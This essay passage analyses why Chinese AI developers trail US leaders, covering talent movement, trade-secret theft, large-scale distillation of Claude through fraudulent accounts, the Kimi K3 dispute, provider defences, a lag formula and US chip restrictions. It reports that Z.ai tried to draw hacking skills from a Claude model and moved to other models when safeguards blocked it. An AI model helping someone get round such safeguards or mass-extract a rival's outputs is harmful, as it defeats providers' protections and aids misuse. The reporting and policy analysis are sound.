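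Researchers mostly move from China to the United States, where the leaders are. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, so at most 13 could have taken their experience back to China. She reports that researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

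Qian gives several reasons why Chinese companies struggle to attract these people. A shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try new ideas, and the most advanced work happens elsewhere. She also estimates that pay is roughly an eighth of the US level. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. The Chinese teams are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

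Head counts are a poor guide to how much knowledge moves, since one person with the right experience can save a team months. Qian names two prominent returnees, Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. According to Antena 3's *CNN*, Yang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and turned down a job offer from a senior Apple executive to start a company in China. He finished his doctorate in 2019, before GPT-3, so he can't have brought home the method for building a modern chatbot. He brought the ability to research such methods, which is more useful to a company that wants to build its next model unaided.

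Researchers also move from leaders to followers within the West. Epoch AI cites people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but notes that others go the opposite way and that many leave universities for the companies with the most chips.

### Talk between researchers

Conversation is probably the fastest channel, but hardly anyone records it, so there is little evidence about it. It suits short pieces of information, such as which of several plausible methods worked. DeepSeek lost time on process reward models and tree search before dropping both, and a friend at another laboratory could have warned its researchers in a sentence. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways knowledge spreads but does not try to measure it.

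Leaders of rival companies often know each other. Antena 3 reports that Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, taught Yang at Tsinghua University and called him the most talented student he had met in recent years. Nobody has shown that the two exchange technical secrets. But if friends talk about their work even occasionally, a result at one company can influence experiments at another within days, long before publication.

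### What products reveal and what thieves take

Rivals can learn more from a programming agent than from a product's speed and price. The agent often works on the customer's own computer, where the customer can see which files it opens, which commands it runs and how it checks its work. A follower can then design training tasks that reward the same behaviour. It can observe the behaviour in days but needs months to act on it, because it has to work out for itself how to train a model to do the same.

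Theft can give followers details they couldn't learn by observation. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets. They said he had copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips, the computers built around them and the software that lets thousands of chips train one model. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

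A thief with files like these still has to train a model, and may lack the chips the files describe. Stolen model weights work at once, but they contain no instructions for running a training cluster.

### Knowledge that flows back to the leaders

DeepSeek has contributed at least two methods that other developers now use: GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and multi-head latent attention. A language model keeps a set of numbers in memory for every token it has read, and in a long conversation these take up a great deal of space. Multi-head latent attention compresses them, which makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek published both methods, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could read about them at the same time as everyone else.

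Epoch AI concludes from this that shared ideas help a follower close the gap only if it learns more from the leader than the leader learns from it. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, and someone publishes a method that doubles what each can do with a given chip. Both benefit equally, so the leader is still ten times ahead. Chinese companies that publish their weights and methods may give away more than they learn from closed rivals' papers.

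Distillation is different because it mostly helps weaker models, which can learn a great deal from a stronger model's answers.

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues refined strict distillation with a setting called temperature, which brings out the teacher's less likely choices. It replaces each of the teacher's probabilities p(x) with

p(x)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(y)^(1/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to Canberra as the capital of Australia, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. At a temperature of 2, these become 69%, 21% and 10%. The order stays the same, but the student now gets a much stronger signal that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Melbourne.

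Matching the teacher model's full probabilities is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. Rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI can't see the full probabilities, so they use distillation in the loose sense. They collect questions, have the teacher answer them, throw out bad answers and fine-tune their own model on the rest.

*The Distillation Game* showed that the most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep their models' raw reasoning private.

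A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns by trial and error rather than by copying Claude's answers, so the line between distillation and a follower's own reinforcement learning is less clear than the public argument suggests.

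### What R1 passed on to smaller models

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with the same roughly 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1. It used the loose method even though it had R1's weights. Epoch AI lists the results.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
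| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. It scored only three percentage points below R1 on MATH but more than nine below it on the science questions of GPQA. The smallest student still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. How much of a teacher's ability a student keeps therefore depends on the test, and a company that reports only school mathematics will make its small model look much closer to the teacher than it is.

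DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions. That model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's solutions worked much better than reinforcement learning and took less computing.

The computing cost is small. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, or about 5,000 per example. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter student on that text once takes 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On H800 chips at a quarter of their peak speed, that is about 860 chip-hours, or $1,700 at $2 an hour. Several passes would still cost less than $10,000. But this only works because Alibaba had already paid to train the Qwen base models. Distillation replaces part of post-training,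 so the follower still has to make or download a good base model.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as much as the models distilled from R1 needed. It quotes Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

### The accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another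 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
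| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, which later press reports gave as "nearly 200 million". The totals are a poor basis for comparing companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's.

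The total also overstates how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least part of this material for training. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning tasks and to do research on model design. Any AI developer could benefit from using a stronger model for programming, whether or not it trains on the answers.

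If the claim about customers' requests is right, it also affects measurements of lags. Someone who tested DeepSeek's model through the company's own service could sometimes have been scoring Claude instead. Testers who run downloaded weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, don't have this problem.

The FBI, NSA and CISA also took up the accusations in an advisory on 8 September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which the agencies said had been mining American models since 2024. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

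Anthropic identified the companies partly by matching account data to the public profiles of their staff and, in some cases, by sharing information with other firms that had seen the same users. This is good evidence that people at these companies used Claude on a large scale, but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't show how much any finished model gained. For example, Anthropic says the text went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the first Qwen 3.5 models could have learned little from Opus 4.6, one of the two models Anthropic says Alibaba copied. Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 model in February, the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

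### The case of Kimi K3

The dispute was fiercest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had made it by distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot soon spread of a K3 answer identifying the model as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that a significant share of them did the same.

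This could happen in at least three ways. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers. K3 may have learned the name from web pages that contain Claude's answers, just as DeepSeek-V3's training text contained many answers by OpenAI models. Or, if Anthropic's September account is right, some people who thought they were using a Kimi model were talking to Claude itself. If the downloaded weights behave the same way, the third explanation fails, but that result would not distinguish between the first two.

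The dates cast doubt on Kratsios's account. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to generate the data, train a model and release it. He did not think distillation alone could produce such a strong model in that time.

He is right about the whole model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would have needed a long pretraining run. But a company could quickly collect the data for a late round of fine-tuning. At nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the peak rate that Anthropic reports for Alibaba, it would take under seven hours to collect as many examples as R1's students used. Fable could therefore have influenced K3's final stage at most. In its account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic names Opus, an older line of Claude models, as the main source, and Moonshot had been able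 to use those models for much longer.

### What the accused companies answer

Moonshot denies that it made K3 by distillation. Its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, credits three in-house techniques, described in UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. He said that MuonClip makes training on 20 trillion tokens of text as effective as training on 40 trillion, halving the cost of reaching a given performance. A new form of attention lets the model handle texts ten times as long for ten times the training cost, whereas the cost of ordinary attention grows faster than the length. The third technique changes how information passes between the model's layers, which Huang said keeps training stable at K3's size and makes the finished model 25% more efficient to run.

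These are a company's claims about its own product, but some outside researchers take them seriously. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and some to K3's technical innovations.

Moonshot and its accusers are largely talking about different stages of the work. Better attention and a better optimizer make pretraining cheaper and let a model handle longer texts. Text from Claude would mainly improve post-training, where a model learns to reason, write programs and use tools. Both accounts could be true, and Huang's three techniques don't rule out that Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers.

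A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and said that developers everywhere use distillation, including those in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). TechCrunch reports that Elon Musk also called the practice widespread and said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal method, which developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to taking a competitor's answers without permission through false accounts. Alibaba had not replied to a June request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

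### Defences

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared information about suspected distillation since April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and tries to trace them to one organisation, so that it can ban them together. It has also tightened checks on who can open certain kinds of account. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, because a summary makes poorer training material. Anthropic also limits how customers can edit a conversation to expose the original reasoning.

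According to The Business Times, sources told Reuters that these measures had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot and contributed to the delay of Z.ai's next large model. The sources are anonymous, and new American limits on chips arrived at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the measures caused.

Followers have responded by switching to models that are easier to distill. One of the Reuters sources said Moonshot had begun to distill models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude and another American company's best model. Protecting a model can therefore slow followers only while no other developer offers a similar model with weaker protection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026)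 is pessimistic about the American effort as a whole.

### How much time distillation saves

Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. Epoch AI has tried to estimate the saving in pretraining compute, but the result depends heavily on the test. Distillation saved a factor of hundreds or more based on the Qwen student models' MATH scores, but only a factor of several based on their GPQA scores.

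Broader sets of tests suggest the smaller figure. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six there. People who compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, which also hints at the smaller figure. However, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse when a question requires a lot of factual knowledge.

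The essay's low-confidence guess from this is that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but not enough to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute four times as effective, the follower can do what the leader could do with 40% of its own compute.

Lambert told TechCrunch that the contribution is shrinking as models grow more complex and companies rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic considers it more important, saying that its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that general reasoning ability learned from Claude carries over to subjects the exchanges barely mention. Anthropic sells Claude and has campaigned for stricter chip controls on China, so it has an interest in a high estimate, just as Moonshot has in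 a low one.

Anthropic compared the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with those of Mythos Preview. It has seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview, so Z.ai must have reached that level by some other route. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and had Claude grade the solutions. Learning from the other company's model saved Z.ai work, but Z.ai still had to create the exercises and train its own model. Even with this help, it needed a few months.

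Distillation therefore looks like one substantial saving among several. It is most valuable to a company that already has a good base model but lacks examples of the newest skills. It can also hide how much a follower could do alone. If the defences against distillation work, the next generation of Chinese models will be better evidence of that than any current estimate.

### Why distillation rarely lets a follower pass the leader

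In strict distillation, the student's error is smallest when its probabilities are identical to the teacher's, so a perfect student would only equal its teacher, and a smaller one usually does worse. Filtering helps a little, because a student trained only on the teacher's correct solutions may make fewer mistakes than the teacher on problems with checkable answers. A student in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* beat o1-preview on a mathematics test, but that is far from being better overall. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its Qwen experiments that distillation is economical and works well, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

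The follower also stays behind because it can't collect answers from a model until the leader releases it, and by then the leader is usually working on a better one. Leaders can also limit their strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while using it in their own research.

A follower that has nearly caught up is still better placed to take the lead later. Epoch AI points out that it then needs only one good idea of its own, or more chips. But it has to find that idea without the leader's model to learn from, and a company that has relied on that model's answers may have had less practice at finding such ideas. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax depended heavily on Anthropic's release schedule and switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

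## How much of the lag compute explains

The leaders have far more computing power than the followers who stay half a year behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

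Such a large compute deficit is consistent with a lag of only half a year because the leaders' effective compute grows many times over each year. A follower with a small fraction of their effective compute today has about as much as they had recently.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens to large and small developers as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

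performance = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better methods improve fₐ. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spender can reach levels nobody has reached.

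Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the price performance of chips doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for machine-learning chips. That doubling is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. At these rates, the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that costs the leader $100 million today would cost $24 million in a year and less than $1.5 million in three years. A developer with a steady budget of $10 million could afford it after about 19 months. But if the leader were still spending $100 million three years from now, it could train a model that would cost $7.4 billion with today's chips and methods. The smaller developer could match the leader's old model but would still have only a tenth of the leader's compute.

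This basic model assumes that spending stays constant, everyone gets improvements at the same time, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. Leaders have raised spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. Open weights and theft let followers avoid the cost of training. Followers can also catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, extra compute gained leaders almost nothing.

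### A rule for the lag

The same reasoning leads to a rough formula for the lag. The formula is the author's own calculation, not a published result. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower's grows just as fast. The follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, but copying from others makes each operation go b times as far, so its effective compute is b/k of the leader's. The leader had that amount when its own effective compute was k/b times smaller than today. Therefore g^lag = k/b, or

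lag = ln(k/b) ÷ ln(g),

with the lag in years.

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10). If each year the leader's training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, g is 15. If copying saves no compute (b = 1), the lag is 0.85 years, or about ten months. If copying cuts the compute the follower needs to a third (b = 3), the lag falls to about five months.

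IFP used a similar approach and got similar results. It estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the leaders about 13 months ahead, while the formula gives 12. IFP also estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, or half. For the formula to halve the lag, b must equal the square root of k, which is 4 in this case. The non-profit 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has a similar view, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because 80,000 Hours takes its figure from IFP, and IFP relied on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1.

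The formula can also be used to calculate k/b from the lag. If the lag is half a year and g is 15, k/b must be the square root of 15, or about 3.9. A follower six months behind thus has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute, however many chips it owns. If it has a tenth of the leader's chips, it must be getting 2.6 times as much effective compute from each chip as the leader does. If it has a sixteenth, it must be getting about four times as much.

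We can't tell from this where the extra efficiency comes from. Distillation is one possible source. Another, according to ChinaTalk, is that a company can wait a few months and buy the same training tasks and datasets for far less than the first customers paid. A follower's own inventions would have the same effect on the formula. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's answers is a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that people have exaggerated its effect and that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If that is right, the followers must be better at research than IFP's estimate implies, because the measured lag is the same either way.

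A follower can also have worse methods than the leader, which makes b smaller than 1. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power, which corresponds to b = 1/4. A developer with that value of b and a tenth of the leader's chips would be 16 months behind.

The formula depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful:

- **Effective compute alone determines capability.** The single multiplier for better methods is only an approximation, as Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also notes.
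- **The compute gap stays the same.** If k doubled every year, the lag would grow by about three months a year.
- **Copying saves the same amount on every task.** It clearly doesn't, since R1's students kept far more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science.
- **The ratio of compute applies to training.** The ratios of 10 and 16 compare all of a company's computing, which also includes experiments and serving customers. The ratio for training runs could be larger or smaller.

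### How fast methods improve

The least certain part of g is the yearly gain from better methods. Researchers infer it from how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score, so the estimate depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues report that in image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a gain of 2.5 times a year.

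In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared language models released between October 2022 and September 2023 with those released between July 2024 and March 2025. They estimated that the earlier developers would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the later scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 and a half months apart, so compute efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the total factor was 11, or 4.4 a year.

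The cost of training the smallest GPT-2 model has fallen much faster. At $2 per chip-hour, the record run in the NanoGPT speedrun cost $12 in June 2024 and less than $1 in May 2025. The chips stayed the same, so the whole saving, about 19-fold a year, came from better methods and code. But the speedrun's volunteers were optimising one tiny model for one target, and each trial cost them almost nothing. Some of their tricks won't work on large models, and a company can't afford to try out thousands of ideas at full size.

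The table shows the lag for each of these rates if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower has a tenth of it.

| Evidence on methods | Gain per year | Lag without copying | Lag if copying triples efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 10.9 months | 5.7 months |
| Assumption used above | 3 times | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times | 9.7 months | 5.0 months |
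| MATH Level 5 | 4.4 times | 8.9 months | 4.7 months |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 19 times | 6.1 months | 3.2 months |

The estimates of progress differ by a factor of almost eight, but the lags differ by less than a factor of two because the formula uses the logarithm of g. The lag is similarly insensitive to the growth rate of compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. At that rate, the lag without copying would be 11 months instead of ten. The lag depends far more on how much followers save by copying than on which estimate of progress is used.

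The language-model rates are less reliable than they look. In Mertens and colleagues' results, all of the shared progress came between the first period and a middle one, from October 2023 to June 2024, and none after that. Developers surely kept improving their methods after mid-2024, so this pattern probably reflects noise in the data. A yearly rate calculated from these results could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

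### Scale or secret methods

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether the leading developers owe their position to compute or to a "secret sauce" of proprietary methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's MMLU-Pro score and an estimate of its training compute. Then they fitted the equation

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

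The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantages, and the remainder is what is specific to a single model. The figure of 0.79 means ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explained 14%, and 47% was specific to individual models. Compute mattered much more for the best models, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from scale.

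They also found large differences in efficiency between companies. They estimate that Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. They list the use of teacher models as one possible reason, so part of a company's efficiency advantage may come from distillation. Efficiency varied almost as much within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. By the formula above, a factor of 41 is equivalent to more than 16 months of progress. Some of these models were specialized, which exaggerates the spread, but the variation within companies helps to explain how a company as rich and experienced as Meta could lose a year with Llama 4.

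The figure of 80% to 90% describes how the best models improved over time, while they used thousands of times more compute, so it isn't the share of the lag that compute explains. A lag depends on the difference between two developers on the same date. One may have ten or 16 times the other's compute, and a fivefold difference in efficiency then matters a great deal. By Mertens and colleagues' estimates, OpenAI was about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which is close to Liang's figure of four. However, the margin of error for OpenAI is so wide that it may have been no more efficient than DeepSeek.

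The growth in compute also looks larger than it was, because the best early model in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, four months after OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the best late model. GPT-4 already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was at most about 400-fold. Scores also rose less from GPT-4 than from Llama 2, so it is hard to say how the share due to compute would change if GPT-4 were the starting point.

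Outsiders have to guess how much compute closed models used, and the figure for GPT-4.5 is one of those guesses. When Mertens and colleagues excluded every model whose compute figure came from the website that supplied these guesses, compute was still the largest factor. But this also excluded many of the frontier models in question. On MATH Level 5, the only other benchmark they tried, compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

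Reasoning models are the most important omission. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including o1, because their data don't capture the compute these models use while answering. When the ten were included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the main factor. Since the data ended in March 2025, most frontier models have been reasoning models, so compute may explain less of today's differences than of those in 2023.

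### Making up for a tenfold deficit

Anson Ho concluded in an April 2026 Epoch AI essay that followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall. He considered whether they could do so by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models.

A shortage of chips may help a developer invent, because it forces the developer to be efficient and to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. A leader loses far more money when an untested method ruins a training run, so it tends to use methods it knows. DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning suggest that a shortage does lead to invention. But Ho expects the leaders to invent more overall, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers, and because some inventions save more compute in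 larger runs.

He thinks the other two ways are not enough either. The leaders copy methods too, and he guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, not a tenfold one.

Ho has doubts about his own conclusion. He calls the evidence on distillation patchy and doesn't rule out another breakthrough like reasoning models that would help followers catch up. Compute and success are also only loosely related, as with Grok 3 and Grok 4, and he guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is another example. His data mostly cover training runs, although his argument is about companies' total compute.

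His conclusion is compatible with a short lag. To compete at the frontier in his sense, a follower would need to make up the whole factor of ten. If it makes up a factor of five, then by the formula it would be only three months behind. Three months would matter little to a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous capability will spread, but the remaining factor of two may determine whether the follower can ever lead.

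### A small score gap can hide a growing lag

Ho considers a follower whose compute grows along with the leader's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers developers with small fixed budgets, whose "meek" models improve only because chips and methods do. It proves that whether these models eventually perform as well as frontier models depends on how performance is measured.

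If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C produces, they call a measure meek when

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every b > a > 1. Here a and b are the yearly growth factors of the small developer's and the leader's effective compute (this b has nothing to do with copying), C₀ is the compute they start with, and t is time in years. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "mighty" if the difference doesn't shrink to zero. They assume that more compute never makes performance worse. Any measure with an upper limit is then meek, including every benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided its growth is regular enough.

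They illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and cares how often it is right. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually serve this engineer almost as well as expensive ones. The other wants a model that can finish the longest possible tasks with a tolerable number of errors. Task length has no obvious limit, so the largest models will always be worth more to this engineer.

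The score gap on a single benchmark can shrink while the follower's lag stays the same. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. On that basis, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute makes about 43% more errors. If the leader's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the follower's falls from 14.3% to 1.4%. The score gap shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.4, but the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and the same lag.

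With a fixed budget, a small developer can fall further behind in time while it catches up in score. If chips and methods together improve its effective compute 4.2 times a year and the leader's grows 15 times, the lag grows by

1 − ln(4.2) ÷ ln(15) = 0.47 years per year,

or more than five months each year. The best open-weight models have not fallen behind like this since early 2025, so their developers must have raised their compute almost as fast as the leaders or found other ways to compensate. Ho's weak guess is that the overall compute gap has hardly changed.

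Fogelson and colleagues' theorems show why narrowing score gaps are poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering. But the theorems are about the very long run and don't show how soon scores converge.

### The restrictions of November 2026

The United States has moved to restrict China's remote access to AI chips, which will in effect test how much followers depend on rented chips. American rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data in their suitcases to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the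 end of 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent. Officials decide case by case whether to grant a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

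The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at a quarter of their peak speed, that many chips perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. A follower could still use them for experiments or to train a small model. Data centres that share work count together, so a company can't avoid the threshold just by dividing one large run among several of them.

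The formula gives a rough comparison between what the restrictions could do and what American developers could achieve by blocking distillation. All the figures assume that g is 15.

| Change for the follower | Extra lag |
|---|---|
| Loses a quarter of its compute | 1.3 months |
| Loses a third of its compute | 1.8 months |
| Loses three-quarters of its compute | 6.1 months |
| Loses a threefold saving from copying | 4.9 months |

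For China as a whole, losing all rented chips would therefore matter less than losing everything it gains from copying, but the effect on a company that rents most of its chips could be much larger. These delays would appear gradually, as companies finish models trained under the new conditions.

The Business Times carried a Reuters report in late November about the first signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed American developers' safeguards against distillation. The same person said that Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

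Blocked distillation may have contributed to the missed date in November. The chip rule can hardly have done so, since it took effect on 19 November and gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The delay attributed to chips is still a prediction. A third possible cause is the size of the model. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, and a training run that large could easily be late even without US restrictions.

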